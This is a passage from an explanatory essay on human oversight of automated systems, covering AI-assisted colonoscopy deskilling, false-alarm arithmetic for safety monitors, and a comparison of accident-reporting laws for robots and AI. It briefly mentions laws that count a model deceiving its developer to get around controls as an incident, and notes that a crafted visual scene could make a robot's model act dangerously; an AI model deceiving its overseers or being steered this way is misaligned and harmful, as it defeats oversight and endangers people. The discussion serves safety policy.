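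The detection rate on days with AI is another reason for doubt, because it was only 25.3%, lower than before the centers had AI. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by an average of about eight percentage points, which would have brought the rate to around 36%. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive even with AI on, but a change in patients could also have lowered the rates with and without AI. The centers with the highest initial rates had the biggest falls, as we would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

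In June 2026, a Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The figures are the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
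|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. The results for experienced doctors make a lasting fall as large as the one in Poland unlikely. But Pedersen and colleagues did their testing after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Any harm may be temporary, or it may mainly affect growths too small to count in the Norwegian measure.

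### When only one alarm in 106 is real

If people can't watch all the time, a company might use software to watch the machines and alert a person. Suppose one robot action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the software catches 95% of dangerous actions while wrongly flagging 1% of safe ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are dangerous and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

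**95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%, or about one in 106**

A fleet that performs 10,000 actions a day would produce about 101 alarms. Spending five minutes on each would take more than eight hours. There is a 39% chance that the first 100 alarms would all be false, and someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time. Most people would soon stop checking carefully, as the Therac-25's operators did with its error messages. If the supervisor checks one alarm in ten at random, the software and supervisor together catch only 9.5% of the dangerous actions.

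Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and noted that designers often forget how rare the danger is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Hospitals have had this problem with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sánchez describes an evaluation of one widely used system, covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which about 88% of the alerts were false and the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

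Making the software more sensitive barely helps with false alarms:

| Change to the software | Alarms that are real | Dangerous actions missed per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 106 | 5 |
| Catches every dangerous action | 1 in 101 | 0 |
| Flags only 0.1% of safe actions | About 1 in 12 | 5 |
| A second, equally good monitor must agree | About 1 in 2 | 10 |

The last row assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, but two AI models trained on similar data may make the same ones. Requiring both monitors to agree also doubles the number of dangerous actions missed.

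### How many machines can one person watch?

Robotics researchers use a simple formula for the largest number of robots one person can help:

**number of robots = 1 + (time a robot works alone ÷ time it takes to help it)**

If a robot works for nine minutes and then needs help for one, the answer is ten. But this assumes that the robots take turns, leaving the person no time to rest or deal with anything unexpected. Suppose instead that each robot needs help 10% of the time, at random:

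| Robots per person | Chance that two or more need help at once |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 61% |

If one person supervises 20 robots, a faulty update could make all 20 need help at the same time. Some hazards also don't trigger a request for help, so the supervisor has to spot them. A supervisor who checks the 20 camera feeds in turn, for three seconds each, leaves each robot unwatched for 57 seconds of every minute.

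Even a supervisor looking at the right screen may be too slow. If they take five seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press stop, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Bainbridge's rule was that a person can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the possible harm is unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

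The time an operator has to respond also depends on how visibly the machine fails. An automatic controller can mask a growing fault by compensating for it. When it can no longer compensate, the operator faces a sudden emergency. For example, a robot that grips harder as its hand wears out might seem to work normally until it drops something. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor such unusual changes and to fail obviously.

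### What helps, and how good the evidence is

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work with the AI off, and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it. There is some evidence that skills fade without practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had forgotten several routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system. But the Polish doctors did almost half their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if their skills really declined, regular practice didn't prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

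Some skills may not be worth preserving. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained on robots wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says surgeons can now deal with many complications without opening the abdomen. But a hospital still needs someone who can convert to manual surgery if the robot fails.

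The case for fewer and clearer alarms is stronger because it follows from the arithmetic. The details of the alarms matter too, since some of the Norwegian doctors found their system's sound signal disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting. A company still has to check that people respond to the alarms that remain.

Letting workers stop a machine without penalty is sensible, and car factories have long let assembly workers stop the line. The evidence comes mostly from companies that changed many other things too, so it is hard to say how much this measure helps. But in the alarm example, where 105 out of 106 alarms are false, a manager who penalises unnecessary stops would punish almost everyone who takes alarms seriously. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, similarly says that doctors may find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling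 it.

Two-person checks work best when the second person doesn't know the first one's answer. If each of two people misses 10% of faults independently, together they miss 1%. If the second person accepts half of the first one's mistakes and catches 90% of the rest, they miss 5.5%. The MASAI trial is good evidence that not every case needs two people, since it kept double reading only for the riskier scans and still found more cancers.

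Training and warnings have a weaker record. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch has suggested showing how confident the AI is and making users feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment didn't test either idea.

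### Does the supervisor provide safety or take the blame?

Companies often argue that a machine is safe because a human "in the loop" can check or overrule it. Critics reply that the person mostly takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The best-known example happened in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier, and had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver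 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Doctors could end up in a similar position. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. In September 2026, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England was reported to have received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

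People are still useful in automated systems, despite the critics' objections. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability in how people work is an asset as well as a source of error, because training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it. The hospital physicist who reproduced the Therac-25's fault is a good example. But he had time to investigate and the authority to take the machine out of service, which a person watching 20 robots may not have.

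To test whether supervisors can spot danger in time to act, a company could add recordings of dangerous movements to the video they watch and count how many they catch. This puts no one at risk. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the failure rate would make operators distrust the system, so the company should tell supervisors about the tests and show them afterwards which movements were recordings. If supervisors catch only six out of 20, the company needs to change the job or add automatic protection, and it shouldn't blame the supervisor for the next accident.

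## Incident reporting rules compared

A supervisor who stops a robot in time prevents one accident, but people at other sites with the same robot learn about the danger only if someone reports it. Hospitals kept using the Therac-25 for months because nobody told them about the injuries elsewhere. Many companies must now report accidents by law, but governments wrote separate rules for workplaces, medical devices, road vehicles and AI models, and an accident with an AI-run robot can fall outside all of them.

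The table compares six sets of legal reporting duties with NASA's voluntary system for aviation, the best-known example of collecting reports of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Public? | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA (US workplaces) | Employers | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | Mostly, without workers' names | OSHA, or the employer at OSHA's request |
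| FDA (US medical devices) | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries a device may have contributed to; for manufacturers, also some malfunctions | 30 days for manufacturers (5 working days if urgent), 10 working days for hospitals | Yes, in MAUDE | The manufacturer; the FDA can inspect |
| NHTSA (US automated vehicles) | Vehicle makers and operators | Crashes that meet set criteria | 5 days for the more serious ones, monthly for others | Yes, but companies can keep some details confidential | NHTSA, sometimes federal accident investigators |
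| NASA (US aviation) | Nobody has to; pilots, controllers, mechanics and others may | Any safety problem short of an accident | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | Yes, without names | Nobody; NASA analysts read the reports and send warnings |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | No general duty to publish | The provider, in cooperation with national authorities |
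| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, only a yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | The state emergency office reviews reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, only a yearly anonymous summary from 2028 | A new state office reviews reports |

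### Thresholds and deadlines

Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, employers must report a hospital admission to OSHA only if it happens within 24 hours of the incident and involves treatment, and a death only if it happens within 30 days. Most crashes on public roads are exempt. Employers once had to report hospital admissions only when an accident put at least three workers in hospital, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*. A robot usually injures one person at a time, so few robot injuries would have met that threshold before the rule changed in 2015.

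Medical device manufacturers have much longer to report. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives them 30 calendar days after they learn of information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. The period starts when any employee learns of it, under the definitions in eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803*. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, according to CustomsMobile's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*. The FDA therefore depends on manufacturers to report many of the serious injuries linked to their own products.

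The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, collects reports on self-driving vehicles and on vehicles that assist a driver who must keep watching the road. It calls the reports "a primary source of information" about possible defects. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the more serious crashes, up from one, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.

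The two state laws on AI apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of these:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or tampering with them, that leads to injury or death
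- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out by a model without meaningful human oversight, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a faulty model seriously injured one worker at each of 60 warehouses over a month, the total would exceed 50, but a developer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents.

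New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the 72 hours start only once the developer has decided that an incident happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe one did.

### When the EU rule starts

The EU's Article 73 starts to apply on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since the duty to report covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until those dates.

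Even then, Article 73 will cover few of the machines in factories and hospitals. It won't apply directly to machinery, and the equivalent duties in the machinery rules aren't due until August 2028. For medical devices, Article 73 will require companies to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because the EU's device rules already cover physical injuries.

Products already on the market get a further exemption. If a company sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. A supplier that updates its AI every month might lose this exemption quickly, or might argue that every update was minor.

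Under Article 73, after a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule suits AI particularly well because a company can replace a model overnight, perhaps with good intentions, and leave investigators with nothing to test. The machinery rules need the same provision, because a robot with a new model may look exactly as it did before the accident.

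### Three very different counts of robot injuries

The three main American counts of robot accidents differ so much that they hardly seem to describe the same machines. Layne counted deaths, Sanders and colleagues used employers' reports to OSHA, and Suresh and colleagues used insurance claims from Ohio:

| Source | Years | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US death records | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 1.6 |
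| Severe injury reports to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 9.6 |
| Compensation claims in Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 54 |

Ohio alone had more than five times as many robot injury claims a year as OSHA had reports of severe robot accidents. If, for illustration, Ohio accounted for a tenth of the country's robot injuries, there would be about 540 claims a year nationwide, and OSHA's reports would cover less than 2% of them.

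Most of this gap comes from the threshold, since most of the Ohio claims were for minor injuries. The 15% that kept people off work for more than a week amount to about eight a year, or 80 nationwide on the same assumption, which is still eight times the number of accidents in the OSHA reports. Some of those 80 people would have missed weeks of work without going into hospital, so their employers would not have had to report their injuries.

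Coverage also differs. OSHA's public data on severe injuries leave out states that run their own workplace safety agencies, including Michigan, which has many car factories. In 2016, OSHA also estimated that employers might not be reporting half or more of the severe injuries they should.

All three counts also depend on whether somebody wrote "robot" or a similar word in a description. The death records had no code for robots, and they are in restricted files that most outsiders can't check. Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed descriptions. Adding a checkbox for accidents involving a robot or driverless vehicle would cost little and would help more than better search software. The form should also have a space for the make and model, because people will disagree about what a robot is.

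### Did robots kill 61 people or 41?

NIOSH (2017) reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who also worked for NIOSH, later found only 41, even though his study covered two more years. His count must therefore leave out at least 20 of the deaths in the first count, and more if any of his 41 happened in 2016 or 2017.

The 2017 announcement doesn't explain how the researchers counted. They most likely used a broader definition or a looser search than Layne did. The announcement also discusses powered exoskeletons and autonomous vehicles, which not everyone would call robots. This is a guess that only a case-by-case comparison of the two lists could confirm.

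The annual average is 2.5 deaths on the first count and 1.6 on the second. Someone who read these figures as a trend would conclude that deaths had fallen by 38%, when only the method of counting had changed. Regulators will have the same difficulty with AI accidents. In the TruDi reports, for example, it was often unclear whether the AI had anything to do with the injury.

### Late and hidden device reports

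Even a report that meets the threshold may arrive too late to be useful. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from late 2019 to the end of 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The remaining 15% or so had missing or impossible dates.

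About one in six reports with usable dates was late. Twice as many late reports took more than six months as took one to six months. If a faulty device injured one patient a week, a six-month delay could mean 26 more injuries before the FDA heard about the first. More than half of the late reports came from three companies, so the FDA could make a big difference by inspecting a few firms.

For years, the FDA allowed makers of some devices to send summaries of well-known problems to an internal database, hidden from the public, instead of filing individual reports in the public database, MAUDE. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the internal database recorded nearly 10,000 malfunctions.

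The arrangement had a sensible purpose, because thousands of routine reports can hide an unusual one. But a surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have found less than 1% of the year's reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published more than five million of the old reports. Companies can still summarise some malfunctions, but the summaries now go into the public database.

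Vehicle crash reports have had errors too. Some companies classified driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones and vice versa, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. These mistakes could make self-driving cars look more dangerous than they are, or hide crashes they were involved in. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* nevertheless calls mandatory reporting essential. That seems right, because a regulator can correct misclassified crashes only if companies report them.

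### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles (11 km) per hour. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is normally safe, but it was dangerous here because she was under the car.

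Cruise sent NHTSA a report the next day and another within ten days, but neither mentioned the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company's meetings with officials on October 3. Cruise had planned to show officials a video of the crash instead of describing it, but connection problems sometimes prevented them from seeing all of it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

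Three authorities imposed penalties:

| Authority | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000, in an agreement over a criminal charge of filing a false report | November 2024 |

The total of about $2.1 million was tiny for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits, three weeks after the crash, did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The crash alone might have led to a suspension, but state officials also accused Cruise of withholding information.

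The longer deadline NHTSA introduced in 2025 may lead to more complete reports from honest companies. It wouldn't have helped in the Cruise case, because employees knew about the dragging within hours. The omission came to light because there was a video and several agencies were asking about the same crash. After an accident inside a warehouse, the supplier may have the only recording, and there may be just one inspector to ask for it.

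### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

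In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports because it had expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone.

A report goes through several steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives contact details.
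2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the person to ask questions.
3. They return the part with the person's name on it and remove other details that could identify anyone.
4. If the danger seems urgent, they send a warning to the FAA and others who can deal with it.
5. The report goes into a database that anyone can search.

The reporter also gets limited protection. The FAA may still rule that a pilot broke a regulation, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days and the violation was accidental. This gives pilots a good reason to report accidental violations quickly. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

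NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Near misses are valuable because there are so many more of them than accidents. Suppose a faulty update causes hospital carts to injure someone once in every million trips and to narrowly miss someone 50 times. If all the hospitals using the carts make 100,000 trips a month between them, the first month would look like this:

| What staff report | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
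|---|---|---|
| Every injury | 0.1 | 10% |
| Every near miss | 5 | 99% |
| One near miss in ten | 0.5 | 39% |

Even if staff reported only one in ten near misses, the supplier would be about four times as likely to get a warning in the first month as it would be with injury reports alone.

Like the device reports in MAUDE, voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. They also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come within about a nautical mile of each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021. In 85 of those cases, they were very close. The FAA had access to these records but had not moved the helicopter route.

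### Copying the system where firms compete

A hospital or warehouse could easily copy NASA's form, but the protection that makes pilots use it is harder to copy. Pilots fear losing their licences, and the FAA can promise not to take them away. Porters and warehouse workers have no such licence and are more likely to fear their employer, so a regulator's promise wouldn't help much. The employer would have to agree not to punish people for honest reports, and the workers would have to believe it.

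Companies have their own reasons not to report incidents. A robot maker might gain customers when a rival has an accident, so it may have little reason to share information that could prevent one. Airlines also compete, but many fly the same types of aircraft, and a crash at one can frighten passengers away from all of them. A robot maker's lawyers might also point out that a written record of a near miss could show, in a later lawsuit, that the company knew about the danger.

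Both problems have partial solutions. Under a 2005 US law, reports that hospitals send to approved patient-safety organisations cannot be used in most lawsuits. Since 2007, airlines have pooled flight data and safety reports in a programme run by the non-profit MITRE. Each airline can compare itself with the whole industry without seeing another airline's data.

Robot companies could start by reporting a simple figure, such as how many times per 1,000 hours a safety system stopped a robot within half a metre of a person. The robots could count these stops automatically, so nobody would have to admit a mistake. However, a company with a more cautious safety system would report more stops, and customers could easily conclude that its robots were more dangerous. The figures would be more useful for spotting a sudden rise after an update than for ranking companies.

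### One accident under all the rules

In a hypothetical case set in March 2027, a driverless cart carries clean linen between floors of a private hospital in Buffalo, New York. The supplier built the cart's software by adapting another company's frontier model, and sent the hospital an update two days ago. A porter is holding a door open when the cart swings towards her and breaks her ankle against the frame. She is admitted to hospital for surgery that evening.

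The hospital has to tell OSHA within 24 hours because the injured woman is a worker and was admitted for treatment. If a doctor had put her leg in plaster and sent her home, the hospital would only have had to record the injury in its own log. If she had jumped out of the way unhurt, it would not have had to record anything.

The FDA's rules come close to covering a hospital employee injured by a linen cart, because they count employees injured by a device at work as patients of the hospital. But the rules apply only to medical devices, and a linen cart is almost certainly not one. If it were, the hospital would have ten working days to tell the manufacturer, which would then have 30 days to tell the FDA, so the agency might not hear about the accident for about six weeks. NHTSA's rules don't apply because the cart isn't a road vehicle.

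New York's AI law probably wouldn't apply either. The only category that might fit is loss of control of a frontier model causing injury, and neither New York nor California defines "loss of control". The developer could argue that a model which misjudged a gap had made an ordinary mistake. The developer might also never hear about the accident, since the law doesn't require the cart's supplier to tell it.

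When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she stated that a developer reporting on a model modified by another company may describe the limits of its knowledge (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). That is fair to the developer, but an investigator would still need to get the missing information from someone else.

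In the EU, the cart would count as machinery, so Article 73 wouldn't apply. The employer would have to report the injury under national law, and the manufacturer would have to tell the authorities if it concluded the cart was dangerous. A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and that might include a serious injury to a porter, but the developer, too, would first have to find out what had happened.

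In Buffalo, then, the only compulsory report would probably be the one to OSHA. The hospital would have to give its name, the place and time, the type of event, the number and names of the injured workers, a contact person and a "brief description". "Porter struck by delivery cart while holding door" would be enough. It would leave out nearly everything needed to prevent the next injury:

| Missing fact | Why it matters | Who probably has it |
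|---|---|---|
| The version of the model | The update may have changed how the cart drives | The supplier |
| Camera images and sensor readings | The porter may have been out of view, or in view but ignored | The supplier, if the cart saved them |
| The cart's instructions | An order to hurry may have changed its route | The hospital or the supplier |
| The model's output and the safety system's response | Either the model or the safeguard may need fixing | The supplier |
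| Attempts to stop the cart | Staff may have had no time or no working button | The hospital |
| Similar events elsewhere | Other hospitals may need a warning | The supplier, and perhaps the developer |

The description doesn't even contain the word "robot", so a researcher searching for robot accidents would probably miss it.

The exact images matter more for an AI model than for an older machine. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a visual scene that makes such a model act dangerously. If a poster on the wall had affected the cart this way, nobody could tell from a one-line description.

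The report that frontier developers send to California wouldn't contain these facts either. It has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. New York requires the same four items, although its new office can require more by rule.

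NHTSA's crash form is better in this respect because it has included a field for the software version. Companies have often marked their answers confidential, so only the regulator can compare versions. OSHA could add the same field to its form for accidents involving robots.

### A common form and a flight recorder

In February 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a voluntary common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 items, only some of them mandatory, cover the harm, the people affected, the industry, the data, the model and the task it was doing. Governments can add the framework to their own rules. If they use the same items, a regulator in one country could recognise an accident similar to one in another. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which covers near misses.

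The European Commission wants its rules to fit with this framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. Its template for Article 73 of the AI Act could become the first widely used form for AI accidents. The Act required the guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission was still accepting comments on a draft until November 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. The draft also covers how Article 73 fits with other EU reporting duties, which companies will need to know if one accident falls under several laws.

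People can't fill in a common reporting form if nobody recorded the facts. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder. For a robot run by AI, the recorder should save at least the model's version, the images and instructions it received, the movements it requested, and any occasion when a person or safety system overrode it. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and providers to store them for at least six months.

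One objection is the cost of storing video, but the linen cart could keep only the last 30 minutes and save them permanently when it stops suddenly or someone presses a button. The recorders in ordinary cars already work roughly this way. If the cart has four cameras, each producing 5 megabits of video per second, it records 9 gigabytes an hour, so 30 minutes would take up 4.5 gigabytes. Keeping all the video from 1,000 such carts working ten hours a day would take 90 terabytes daily, which would be expensive and mostly pointless.

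Investigators also need the old model so they can run it again on the same images. A model with 62 billion parameters, the size of the one Amazon uses on its robots, takes up about 124 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so twelve monthly versions would fit on an ordinary hard disk. The obstacle is more likely to be legal than technical, because the cart's supplier may only rent access to a model that the developer later withdraws. Their contract should therefore require the developer to keep each version for a fixed time.

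Companies also worry about trade secrets. California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the copies sent to state legislators may have parts removed, CalMatters (2025) reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed log could help a competitor copy a product or an attacker find a weakness, and camera images from a hospital would show patients. But a version number reveals very little. Regulators could publish the version and the cause, and let only investigators see the images and the model's outputs.

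The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with, because the log investigators use to explain an accident can also be used to prove that a company was at fault. Promising companies complete protection would be unfair to people like the porter, who may need that evidence to get compensation. Following aviation and protecting only reports of near misses would make more sense, because there is nobody to compensate. A body without the power to issue fines could collect those reports, while a regulator with that power dealt with injuries and false reports.
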